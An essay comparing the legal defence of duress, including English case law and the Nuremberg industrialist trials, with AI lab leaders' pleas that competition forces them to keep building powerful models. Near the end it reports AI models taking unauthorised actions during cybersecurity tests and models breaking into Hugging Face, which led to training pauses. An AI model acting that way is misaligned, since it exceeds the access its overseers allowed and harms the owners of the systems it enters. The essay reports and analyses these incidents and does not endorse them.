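American courts disagree about "learned helplessness", a condition that prolonged abuse can produce and that English courts can count as part of a defendant's situation under *Bowen*. In the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. BH*, a woman said that her violent husband had forced her to commit a serious crime against her stepson. The trial judge told jurors to consider her "mental and physical condition" and her husband's, but barred them from using expert evidence on battered woman syndrome to decide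 what a reasonably firm person could have resisted. The same court's *State of New Jersey v. Joanne Brennan* confirms that such evidence has no bearing on that question, so New Jersey treats an abused woman's helplessness as part of her temperament. The Ninth Circuit's *5.7 Duress, Coercion, or Compulsion (Legal Excuse)*, guidance for federal trials in the western states, instead treats the evidence as potentially relevant to two elements of the defence.

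The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has changed its position. In a 1977 report it was wary of the phrase "in his situation" because it could not tell whether the phrase covered personal characteristics. It preferred to have jurors decide whether the particular defendant could reasonably have been expected to resist, and it thought his characteristics very important, since threats may be more compelling to someone weak, immature or disabled. A 1993 draft bill went further in that direction, but Parliament enacted neither proposal.

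By the time of the Law Commission's *Murder, Manslaughter and Infanticide* (2006), the emphasis had moved back to an ordinary person. The Commission recommended allowing duress as a defence to murder, which English law still does not do. It reasoned that the law should not stigmatise someone who killed in genuine fear when "an ordinary person of reasonable fortitude" might have done the same, as its *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) explains. The Commission is now reconsidering duress and expects to publish a consultation paper on defences in summer 2027. Some reformers want more allowance for individual weakness. The Howard League, a penal reform charity, complains in its *Response to the Law Commission's 14th Programme of Law Reform* (2021) that the present defence fails people with mental health problems and survivors of abuse.

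### Why temperament is left out

If jurors gave the imagined person all the defendant's traits, including his nervousness and his habit of giving way, that person would do what the defendant did, and every defendant would pass. A standard needs some difference between the defendant and the imagined person, and for a standard of firmness, that difference has to be in firmness.

This argument is sound, but it excludes fewer traits than the courts sometimes suppose. It excludes pliancy, because a pliant person can't also be reasonably firm, but it doesn't exclude being sixteen or having an anxiety disorder. Some anxious people act bravely and others don't, so jurors could allow for the anxiety and still require courage.

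The objection to this line is that it punishes people for weakness they cannot help. *The standard of the reasonable person in the criminal law* lists this among the most serious objections to such standards, along with the fact that they cover people whose failure shows no culpable indifference to others. A man who was born nervous, and became more so because of his childhood, may have tried harder to resist than a naturally calm man who succeeded.

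People may be more willing than philosophers to hold others responsible for their temperaments. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg gave American volunteers 11 invented legal cases, each with 15 facts about the defendant. The volunteers rated how much control the defendant had over each fact on a seven-point scale. Dispositions averaged 5.6, almost as high as actions (5.8) and far above demographic facts such as age (2.8). But the dispositions included hobbies such as collecting vinyl records, which are much easier to give up than timidity.

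A separate group rated how suitable different imagined people were for comparison with the defendant. On a scale of 0 to 100, a generic reasonable person scored 68, one who shared a demographic fact with the defendant scored 55, and one who shared a disposition scored 52. On average, the volunteers barely drew the Code's line between these two kinds of fact. They preferred to include facts of either kind that seemed normal and relevant to the outcome.

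Australia's federal criminal code requires a defendant's response to a threat to be reasonable in the circumstances. This requirement replaced the old comparison with someone of "ordinary firmness of mind". According to guidance from the Attorney-General's Department, people must therefore sometimes endure the threatened harm. The newer test is simpler, but jurors must still decide which facts count as circumstances, including which facts about the defendant matter when judging whether it was reasonable to give in.

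A strict line is less necessary outside court, because a legal rule has to work for thousands of strangers, some of whom will lie about how timid they are. Someone judging blame can hold that a timid researcher should have refused, and still blame her less than a bold one who gave in just as quickly. Her temperament then partly excuses her, but it does not lower the standard for her colleagues.

### Frieda's manuscript

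*Excuse* includes a harder example, which Katz takes from a casebook by Kaplan, Weisberg and Binder. Frieda, an aspiring novelist, works in a jewellery shop. Clarice steals the only manuscript of the novel Frieda has been writing for seven years, and threatens to destroy it unless Frieda leaves the shop unlocked and the burglar alarm off. Frieda does so, and Clarice burgles the shop.

Under the Code, Frieda's duress defense would fail immediately because Clarice threatened property, not a person. We would ordinarily expect a reasonable person to give up some property rather than commit a crime, but Katz thinks it is not obvious whether jurors should consider Frieda's special hopes and ambitions when they judge her firmness.

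The English law of provocation suggests a way to decide which facts count. In *R v Morhall* (1995), which the Court of Appeal discusses in *Bowen*, the defendant was addicted to glue-sniffing and killed after being taunted about it. The House of Lords held that jurors should imagine someone with the ordinary self-control of a person of the defendant's age and sex, but with the defendant's characteristics that made the provocation graver. Morhall's addiction was therefore relevant to how serious the taunts were, but it didn't lower the self-control expected of him.

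Frieda's seven years of work are similar. They make the threatened loss greater, as they would for even the bravest person who had put in the same time. They do not make her less firm, so there is good reason to count them as part of the situation.

The difficulty is that the weight of a loss depends partly on what a person wants. The man who robs a bank to keep his new sports car may love the car as much as Frieda loves her novel. To treat them differently, jurors have to decide that a novel deserves such attachment and a car doesn't. Most people would probably agree, but they would be judging the worth of the attachment as well as its strength.

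A jury could take full account of Frieda's ambition and her manuscript and still convict her, with some sympathy. The shop's owner had done nothing to her, and she could have gone to the police.

### What a lab leader might cite

*Morhall* suggests sorting the facts that lab leaders might offer in their defence into situation and temperament. A fact is part of the situation if it would make the consequences of refusing worse for anyone in the leader's place, however firm, and part of temperament if it only explains why this leader copes badly with those consequences.

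Dependants count as part of the situation, because anyone who supports children or elderly parents has more to lose if their salary stops. The difference may be large for a junior researcher with a mortgage, but close to nothing for a founder whose children would still be rich if the company closed.

A work visa is probably the clearest case of a fact that counts, because it is as tangible as size or health. A researcher whose right to live in a country depends on her job may have only weeks to find another sponsor if she loses it, however brave she is. But the visa helps to excuse her only for avoiding acts that put the job at risk, so it doesn't explain why she stayed silent in a meeting where colleagues objected and nothing happened to them.

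Unvested shares are shares that a company has promised but hands over only to people who stay. They make leaving more expensive for anyone who holds them, so they also count as part of the situation. But they count only as financial pressure, which judges have never considered very hard to resist. Giving them much weight would be odd, because if a bigger financial loss always made a better excuse, a company could make its staff less blameworthy by paying them more.

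Whether investors' demands count as part of the situation depends on what the investors can do. If they can dismiss the chief executive or refuse to fund the company, she faces a real loss if she refuses. If she holds the controlling votes and hates to disappoint people, the pressure comes from her temperament rather than her situation. How the investors got their power also matters. A founder who sold control to impatient investors is a little like the defendants who lose the duress defense under the Code because they recklessly exposed themselves to threats.

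A leader who has devoted years to a project resembles Frieda, so that devotion deserves some weight. But Clarice was going to destroy Frieda's manuscript, whereas a company that pauses keeps its models, its research and most of its knowledge, and its leader mainly loses the chance to finish first. Frieda's novel also endangered nobody, while the lab leader's excuse is for continuing work that may be dangerous.

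Fear of a particular rival is partly situation and partly temperament. Under *Graham*, jurors consider what the defendant reasonably believed the person he feared had said or done. A lab leader can similarly point to what he reasonably believes a rival is likely to build, and how carelessly. A grudge against the rival's founder does not count. To tell the two apart, one could ask whether the leader would be just as alarmed if a company whose executives he had never met held the same lead.

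Competitiveness is entirely temperament. Courts make no allowance for a timid man, even though he suffers more than others from a threat, so a competitive executive should get none for suffering more than others from coming second. If anything, the executive has a weaker claim to sympathy, since her competitiveness has probably helped her career.

A leader's belief that her own company is the safest builder is a choice-of-evils argument and must be judged as one. It fits neither description, because it doesn't add to what she personally stands to lose or weaken her will. If she offers it as a reason for sympathy, she is asking to be forgiven for something she also says was right.

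### A reasonable person or a reasonable AI executive

So far the imagined person has been an ordinary person in the leader's job, with the leader's visa, shares and investors. Lab leaders might prefer to be compared with a reasonable AI executive. The Appeal's *The reasonable person looks a lot like law enforcement* quotes the legal scholar Simon Stern, who observes that once a standard takes the form of a person, people start to argue about how generic that person must be.

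Courts already use specialised versions of the reasonable person. John Gardner mentions the "reasonable public authority", which judges use when they review official decisions. Wu and colleagues note that many American courts also take professional experience into account. This makes sense for knowledge and skill, because a surgeon's competence is better judged against other surgeons than against people without medical training.

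A leader's firmness, unlike her knowledge or her duties, does not count as part of her situation. Suppose a company's safety tests on a new model need another two weeks, and the chief executive cuts them short because a rival released a better model that morning. If we judge her as a person in her position, we ask whether someone of ordinary firmness, who knew what she knows about the model and had the same duties to the company and the same customers to lose, would have held out for two weeks. If we judge her as an AI executive, we would be tempted to compare her with other AI executives. She would then pass if they all cut their tests short, just as she would on the statistical reading.

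A defender of the second standard could reply that "reasonable" does not mean "typical", and that a reasonable AI executive might behave better than any real one. That is fair. But then the words "AI executive" add only the knowledge, duties and pressures of the job, and the ordinary person in her position already has those. The specialised standard makes her excuse easier only if it also brings in the industry's habits. (Whether some occupations demand more firmness than usual is a different question.)

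An American appeals court faced a version of this problem in a 1932 negligence case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. A working radio would have warned the crews, but few tug companies supplied radios at the time. The court held the tugs at fault anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting precautions, and that courts must in the end decide what is required. An industry's custom is some evidence of what is practical, but following it does not prove that a company took enough care.

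People can build habits into the standard without intending to. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, how normal a fact about the defendant seemed best predicted whether volunteers also applied it to the reasonable person. Each extra point on the seven-point normality scale multiplied the odds by about 3.7. The study didn't involve AI companies, but if people inside them think the same way, they will give the imagined executive their own competitiveness because everyone they work with is competitive.

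The lab leaders' best reply is that outsiders misjudge the pressures they face. Chapman and Lemieux open an article on duress with a judicial warning against demanding heroism "in the calm of the courtroom" from people who had to decide in a crisis. There is some psychological evidence for this reply. In an experiment by Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo, people who only heard about an unethical request badly underestimated how likely they were to comply. Someone who has never run a company in a race may be just as wrong about how it feels to fall behind.

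This is a good reason to listen to insiders, but not to make their own conduct the standard. The English courts faced a similar choice in *R v Emery* (1993), where a woman convicted of cruelty to her baby said the child's violent father had left her unable to act independently. The Court of Appeal thought jurors needed help to understand a condition most of them knew nothing about. It allowed doctors to explain what causes such helplessness and how much abuse produces it, but not to say whether her story was true. The jury then had to decide whether a woman of reasonable firmness, abused in the way she described, would have been unable to protect her child.

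Lab leaders can inform outsiders, as the doctors informed that jury, by explaining how quickly customers leave, what investors say in private and how a board reacts to a delay. Outsiders who ignore these accounts will probably judge too harshly. But the leaders are also the people being judged and have an interest in making the pressure sound irresistible, so researchers who left the labs and executives from other dangerous industries may be better witnesses.

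## Pleas that are not about firmness: resistance was pointless, harmful or unwanted

An insider can accurately describe competitive pressure without claiming that it was too strong to withstand. A chief executive explaining why her company trained its latest model might make three separate claims that sound like one explanation. She might say that rivals were so close that she had no choice, that someone worse would have built the same thing if she had stopped, and that AI will cure diseases that kill millions of people.

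Of a lab leader's pleas, only the claim that she had no choice calls for a comparison with the person of reasonable firmness. If someone worse would have built the model, she may have a justification, and even the firmest person might have built it with a clear conscience. She could also have built it in the hope of curing diseases, even without rivals. If that hope was her reason, the pressure did not cause her to build it, and the Model Penal Code excuses only people who act "because" of a threat.

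People can honestly make more than one of these claims. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who shot prisoners in the Bosnian war under threat of death, could also say that the prisoners would have been killed even if he had refused. A defendant may plead both a justification and an excuse, but he can't reasonably add that he wanted to do it all along.

### What Amodei and Bessent say about stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

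None of these reasons is about firmness. Amodei uses "infeasible" to describe stopping AI development in general, which no chief executive controls, so he isn't claiming that he is unable to stop his own company. He says the company would stop if he and his colleagues changed their minds about safety, and someone who would stop for a good enough reason is able to stop. If we take him at his word, he has given up the excuse and is relying on a justification.

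Two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had described a dilemma in which not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Amodei proposed "pacing", meaning that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it.

"We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, in remarks quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. At the same event, hosted by the news site Breitbart, he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Congress could legislate a pause, and by "can't" Bessent means that doing so would be a disastrous mistake, not that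 the government is too weak to do it.

Bessent's statement is also about a country, so it excuses a single company less than it may seem to. Amodei writes, in a passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one of them stopped, the others would probably still be ahead of China. A company that uses Bessent's argument therefore has to show that the United States would lose its lead without that company's work.

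### The argument that others would build it anyway

Spelled out, the justification runs roughly as follows:

1. Other companies or countries will build very powerful AI whether or not this company stops.
2. They would build it less carefully, or put it to worse uses.
3. This company's work does not add enough danger of its own, for example by speeding everyone up, to cancel out that advantage.
4. A company may do whatever gives the world the best chance of a good outcome, even if its product might kill people who never agreed to the risk.
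5. This company may therefore continue.

The evidence that others will carry on regardless is mixed. Eight days after Bessent ruled out a pause, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported him saying that the US was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. By November the two governments had started a dialogue on superintelligence and agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the same article says President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the US lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. "The Chinese won't pause" is therefore still a guess about how China would respond to an offer that the US has not publicly made.

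The same doubt applies to rival companies. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies joined the call in September. Each may mean only that they would slow down if the others did, but a rival who would welcome an agreement would not build the technology regardless of what anyone else did. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that company leaders want someone to defuse the race but wrongly believe that nobody can (openparliament.ca). He thinks governments could do it by cutting off the supply of chips and energy for large data centres.

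Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes the danger from China seriously but still disagrees with Amodei. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. So even a stern critic of Amodei accepts, as a last resort, that what others would do can be a reason to continue, but he wants someone to find out first what they would do. That order seems right, because a government that assumes its rival will refuse won't learn whether the rival would have agreed.

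Outsiders struggle to check the claim that Anthropic is safer than its rivals. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and calls this the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). In a post that Axios quotes, he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and says that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

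Strictly, the argument requires only that Anthropic's rivals be worse, not that Anthropic have such a plan. But Amodei set himself a higher standard when he said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, and the company's head of alignment science is not sure it is on track.

### Eighty per cent against sixty

A commenter called RogerDearnaley made this argument in a discussion of Amodei's essay, under StanislavKrym's post on LessWrong, a web forum where people often debate the risks of AI. He writes that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going well when your company moves quickly and about a 60% chance when anyone else in the race does. The figures are his own illustration, though he says that Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 15 to 25%.

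The comparison of 80 with 60 assumes that the company will lead if it continues. It might not. Let *p* be its chance of leading, and let *s* be the number of percentage points by which its presence in the race lowers everybody's odds, because rivals hurry to keep up. The chance of a good outcome if it continues is then

80*p* + 60(1 − *p*) − *s* = 60 + 20*p* − *s*,

while the chance if it stops is still 60. Continuing is better only if *s* is smaller than 20*p*. A company with an even chance of leading can afford to cost the world up to 10 points by speeding up the race, and a company with one chance in four can afford only 5.

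Amodei concedes in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he weighs this against what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, Anthropic's presence both raises and lowers the 60%. Stopping could also slow rivals, if it frightened them or their governments.

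The table shows the chance of a good outcome under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Company continues | Company stops |
|---|---|---|
| It is certain to lead | 80% | 60% |
| It has an even chance of leading | 70% | 60% |
| Even chance, and its presence costs 5 points by speeding up the race | 65% | 60% |
| Even chance, and its presence costs 15 points | 55% | 60% |
| Even chance and a cost of 5 points, but its example raises rivals' odds from 60% to 70% | 70% | 60% |
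| Even chance and a cost of 5 points, but stopping has a one-in-three chance of starting a general slowdown with 90% odds | 65% | 70% |

Nobody has measured these quantities, and modest changes in them reverse the answer. The figure for the company's own carefulness is especially suspect because the people most likely to supply it own shares in the company. Suppose four equally careful companies each put their own figure at 80% and the others' at 60%. Each has a one in four chance of leading, so each calculates that it adds 5 points by continuing. In fact, all four make the race faster and add nothing, because any other winner would have been just as careful.

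Amodei would probably object to the example itself. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with fixed odds, because developers' choices can change how large the risks are. That is fair, but stopping is also a choice, and it may change the odds too. The example also leaves out the option he recommends, which is to continue more slowly.

### Whether any odds would be good enough

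Some critics reject the comparison altogether. They think building something that may kill everyone is forbidden, as murder is, and that a person may not do it just because someone else would do it worse. Suppose two firms are each about to pour an untested chemical into a town's reservoir, and a third firm has a chemical that is somewhat less likely to be poisonous. The third firm should warn the town and try to stop the other two, and it would be strange to think it may quietly pour in its own chemical first.

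A defender might compare the company to a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise probably die. But surgeons normally need consent, though they may operate without it on a patient who is unconscious and can't wait. The public can be asked for its consent, and legislatures exist partly to answer such questions on its behalf.

The critics also have a practical reason to favor a strict rule, even if they care only about consequences. People are bad at judging when they are the justified exception, and worse when the exception would make them rich or famous. A strict rule will sometimes stop someone who was right to make an exception, but it may stop many more who were wrong.

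The rule is hard to treat as absolute, though. If the world had a 1% chance of surviving with a rival in control and a 99% chance with the company in control, a chief executive who stopped would avoid doing wrong herself but lower the world's chance of survival by 98 points. A large enough gap must matter, but a gap of 20 points, estimated by an interested party, seems far too small. Under the Code's choice-of-evils defence, the defendant also does not decide which harm was greater, and no public body has yet weighed the harms for the AI companies.

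Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to about 50, but since reading the November essay he thinks 85 would have been more accurate. His own advice is "You need to stop the car!" The comparison is unfair in one respect, because it leaves out the other cars. In the AI race, the first car over the edge may take everyone with it, so stopping one car does not by itself protect even its own passengers. But Häggström is right that slowing down helps only if someone uses the time to find the edge. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks it would take many years. They disagree about pausing partly because of this difference in estimates,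 which is not a matter of courage.

A leader whose justification fails may still deserve less blame than one who never had a justification in mind. If she honestly and carefully concluded that continuing was best, she made a mistake of judgement, which is much less blameworthy than adopting that conclusion because it suited her.

### Futile martyrdom at Nuremberg

After the Second World War, American military tribunals at Nuremberg tried the heads of three German industrial groups, Flick, Krupp and IG Farben, partly for using forced labourers, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates in their plants. The industrialists pleaded necessity, a term the judges used loosely enough to include duress. They said that the Nazi state had fixed their production quotas and controlled the supply of workers, and that it would have punished them severely for refusing.

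The industrialists' cases are useful because the judges had to separate men the regime had pressured from those who were willing. The comparison with AI companies is limited to the form of the pleas, because lab leaders are imposing a risk, not taking part in an atrocity as the industrialists did, and are not threatened with a concentration camp.

The lawyers in the Flick trial also argued about whether resistance would have been pointless. According to the prosecution's closing statement in *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VI*, the defence lawyer Dr Kraus had asked why the accused should have sacrificed themselves to "a futile martyrdom" when the state would have enslaved the workers and other firms would have filled the orders anyway. The prosecutors replied that Kraus's reasoning would also have given a defence to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, because if he had repented in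 1941, someone else would have taken his place and done much the same.

The plea that resistance was pointless is even weaker than the plea that it would have done harm. At best, it shows that one person's wrongdoing made no difference. If everyone who could refuse relies on this plea, each may be right that refusing alone would change nothing, yet together they keep the system running. The prosecutors pointed out that Germany would not have brought in slave workers without knowing that industrialists would use them.

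They added that the accused had worked themselves into this predicament over many years by giving money to Hitler's election campaign, currying favour with powerful Nazis and putting their leading positions before everything else. Nobody made the founders of AI companies enter the race whose pressure they now describe, so they face the same difficulty, though in a far more innocent form. A researcher who joined later did less to create that pressure.

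### Which pleas succeeded

The Flick tribunal excused four of the six defendants on the forced-labour charge. It accepted that the state had assigned the workers, that managers could not effectively object, and that the secret police would have punished obstruction savagely. It convicted the other two, Friedrich Flick and his associate Bernhard Weiss, because Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought to build more freight cars than the government's quota required and had taken the initiative in obtaining Russian prisoners of war to build them. The judges found that the two men did this to keep the plant near full capacity, not out of fear.

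In US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), US judges drew a general rule from this case. They began with a test from the earlier trial of the leading Nazis, whether "moral choice was in fact possible". An order could deprive a defendant of that choice, but he lost the defence if he was responsible for the order or its execution, went beyond what it required, or acted on his own initiative.

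The Farben judges agreed with the defendants that an executive who defiantly refused to use slave labour would have faced prompt and drastic retaliation, and they found credible evidence that Hitler would have welcomed the chance to make an example of one. This helped the executives who had merely accepted the workers the labour office sent them, but not those responsible for the company's new synthetic rubber and fuel plant at Auschwitz. Farben had chosen the site on the recommendation of Otto Ambros, one of its directors, and the nearby concentration camp was an important factor, though perhaps not the decisive one. The company planned from the beginning to use inmates, and the camp's commander offered about 1,000 for 1941 and 3,000 or 4,000 for 1942. On the slave-labour charge, the tribunal convicted Ambros and four others and acquitted the rest.

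A French tribunal had made a similar distinction in the case of the Roechling steel firm, which the Farben judges also discuss. It convicted Hermann Roechling, who had urged the government to draft about 200,000 Belgian youths for compulsory work. It acquitted two of his colleagues after finding no proof that they had shown initiative.

The plea of necessity failed completely in *United States v Krupp* (1948), where the tribunal convicted eleven of the twelve defendants on the forced-labour charge and acquitted the twelfth for lack of evidence. The judges held that compulsion must make a person do "what otherwise he would not have done". If his will "coincides with the will" of those supposedly compelling him, he has no defence of necessity. The evidence showed that the Krupp firm had an "ardent desire" for forced labour, whereas the Flick defendants had mostly not wanted it.

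The judges in the Krupp case considered whether each defendant honestly believed he was in danger, rather than comparing him with an imaginary person of reasonable firmness. An unusually timid director might therefore have done better before them than before an American jury. The Krupp directors lost because they had not acted out of fear, reasonable or otherwise.

The tribunal also thought the defendants had exaggerated the danger. In all likelihood, Alfried Krupp would have lost his plant for disobeying, and the others would have lost their posts. The defence's own evidence included the case of a General Thoenissen, whom the High Command dismissed for refusing to deport French workers. The judges observed in *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IX* that even in a concentration camp, the defendants would have been no worse off than the thousands of people they exposed every day to starvation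 and air raids. In the same year, the Farben tribunal thought the regime treated disobedient executives much more harshly than the Krupp judges believed.

### Why it matters that the wills coincided

A person can be willing to commit a crime and face an irresistible threat at the same time. Suppose a clerk decides on Monday to embezzle from his employer. On Tuesday a gangster who knows nothing of the plan orders him to do the same thing and threatens to kill his daughter. On Wednesday he takes the money. A person of reasonable firmness would have given in to the gangster, so the clerk passes that part of the test. He still has no excuse if he was only carrying out Monday's plan.

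The clerk had no fair chance to do better, because the gangster would have forced him even if he had changed his mind. That may be a reason not to blame him for the employer's loss. But an excuse like duress is supposed to explain why a wrong act doesn't reflect badly on the person who did it, and the clerk's act does reflect badly on him.

Motives are usually mixed. A person can work both for a regime and against it, so a verdict that he was simply willing or simply forced leaves something out. Ewald Loeser, one of the convicted Krupp directors, had resigned from the firm during the war because he disagreed with some of its policies. The presiding judge, Anderson, was convinced that Loeser had belonged to the underground against Hitler since before he joined Krupp in 1937, and that only a delay in his trial saved him from execution after the 1944 plot. Anderson still felt bound to find him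 guilty, but thought the time Loeser had already spent in prison was punishment enough.

The best feature of the Flick judgment is that it considered particular acts. Flick and Weiss lost their defence because of the extra freight cars, but the judges did not treat everything else in their plants as equally voluntary. The same approach suits AI companies. A leader may have wanted to build powerful AI long before she had a competitor, yet have cut short a safety test only because a rival was about to release a model. Competition would then not excuse her for building the technology, but it might partly excuse the shortened test.

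### Pressed or willing

Amodei's account of his motives fits this pattern. He writes in his November essay that he began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the most effective way to speed up medical research. He writes in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. These are good reasons to want powerful AI, but they would move him just as much if Anthropic had no rivals, and he does not claim that competition made him build it.

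Other leaders may have less attractive motives. Krueger's testimony, published by openparliament.ca, lists the belief that "somebody else will" build AI, the desire to make a lot of money and, for some people, a wish to see AI replace humanity as the next step in evolution. An excuse based on competition does not apply to anyone with that last wish. The desire for money is harder to judge, because a leader may fear losing her company's revenue to a rival and also enjoy earning it. Prestige is harder still to judge, because few people admit that it motivates them.

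People's actions are better evidence of their motives than their statements, and the Nuremberg judges relied mostly on actions. They looked for initiative, such as production beyond the quota. No government sets quotas for AI models, but a company that is behind has a better claim to be responding to pressure than one that is comfortably ahead and still hurries, because the leader sets the pace that the others complain about.

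Lobbying can also show whether a leader was really under competitive pressure. A law that slowed every company equally would relieve that pressure, so a leader who felt it should usually welcome the law. In a post quoted by Axios, the New York politician Alex Bores accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments have yet to require, and a company can have honest objections to a badly drafted bill. But if a company opposes every bill that would also bind its rivals, its plea of competitive pressure becomes hard to believe.

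Sacrifices count in a leader's favour. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and its decision to delay training its next model is similar evidence. But such claims can weaken a plea of pressure. The Krupp defendants said both that the Gestapo had left them no choice and that they had defied it to help their workers, for instance by supporting a company doctor who did not want to carry out an order to interfere with pregnancies. The judges in *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IX* called this "a flat contradiction". That was probably too harsh, since people who give in on large matters often resist on small ones. Still, a company that has sometimes slowed down despite real losses can't also say that slowing down was impossible, and it has to explain why it resisted on those occasions and not on others.

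The Flick prosecutors doubted that Flick would have preferred idle plants to slave labour even if the state had promised not to harm him. Their doubt suggests another way to tell whether competition is pressing a lab leader, which is to ask what she would do if all her rivals credibly stopped tomorrow. Competition is pressing her if she would stop too, but not if she would carry on at the same speed. Most leaders would probably carry on more slowly, with longer tests and less weekend work, so competition could excuse at most the difference between that speed and their present one.

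## Executives: refusing or delaying the next model

Executives who think AI development is moving too fast can act without closing their companies. They can move staff from building models to making them safe, keep a finished model off the market, delay training the next one, or stop training new models and continue selling the old ones. In 2026, AI companies took the first three steps, usually for a few weeks at a time. No leading company has stopped training new models or closed.

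| Step | What the company loses | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|
| Moving staff to safety work | New features and some speed | Customers waiting for the features |
| Withholding a finished model | Sales of something it has already paid for | Customers, including any who would use the model to defend their own systems |
| Delaying a training run | Part of its lead, or more ground if it is behind | Shareholders, and anyone the later model would have helped |
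| Stopping alone | Its place among the leading companies and, in time, most of its revenue | Investors, and staff who hold shares |
| Closing | Everything | Staff, customers and users of its safety research |

Withholding a model is milder than it looks, because the company can still use the model internally, even to help build the next one. Delaying a training run can set the company back more, since every later model may be delayed too.

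A company that stopped training new models while its rivals continued would probably lose business slowly at first. Large customers take a long time to change suppliers, which is one reason some investors were not worried about Anthropic when OpenAI released a stronger model in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). But investors also expect the lead to change with each new generation of models, so a company that never trained another would eventually have little to sell.

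Closing a lab might speed up the race, because rivals would hire many of the staff. A chief executive could rarely close one on her own authority, since directors who disagreed could replace her first.

### Withheld models and interrupted training

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model called Claude Mythos had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, Axios reported. The company let selected partners use the model first instead of selling it to everyone, which temporarily reduced its sales. By 9 November it had released a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

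Anthropic and OpenAI have also been through government-imposed pauses. Fortune (2026) reported that in early summer the Trump administration's export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Complying took no particular firmness, but the episode is some evidence of how a pause affects a lab's business. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) still passed $65 billion by the end of July, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. However, the restrictions affected both companies, so neither had to watch the other gain a lead.

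After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI committed to a two-week halt in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Sam Altman said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause, whereas lab leaders usually plead that they are forced to continue.

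The halt does not seem to have hurt OpenAI much. It released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Within about two weeks, Astra accounted for 13% of the business spending on AI that the expense platform Ramp tracks, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable.

Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. In response, the company paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Teams had to meet set security standards before returning to their previous work. By the time Mills and Sabin reported this on 1 September, Anthropic had resumed most of the paused training.

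These pauses show that executives can interrupt training when they want to. They are weaker evidence of firmness, because pausing takes less firmness after an executive's own models have broken into someone else's computers than before anything has gone wrong. After a break-in, customers and investors will accept the reason for pausing, and carrying on unchanged would also harm the company.

Three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote more generally in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

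The word "unilaterally" matters because a company that can hold back by itself cannot fully rely on the plea of competitive pressure. He accepts that OpenAI can hold back, but also gives the reason it usually won't. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. "Much longer" leaves open when the time will come, and he does not say who at OpenAI would decide that it had.

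### Six weeks in November

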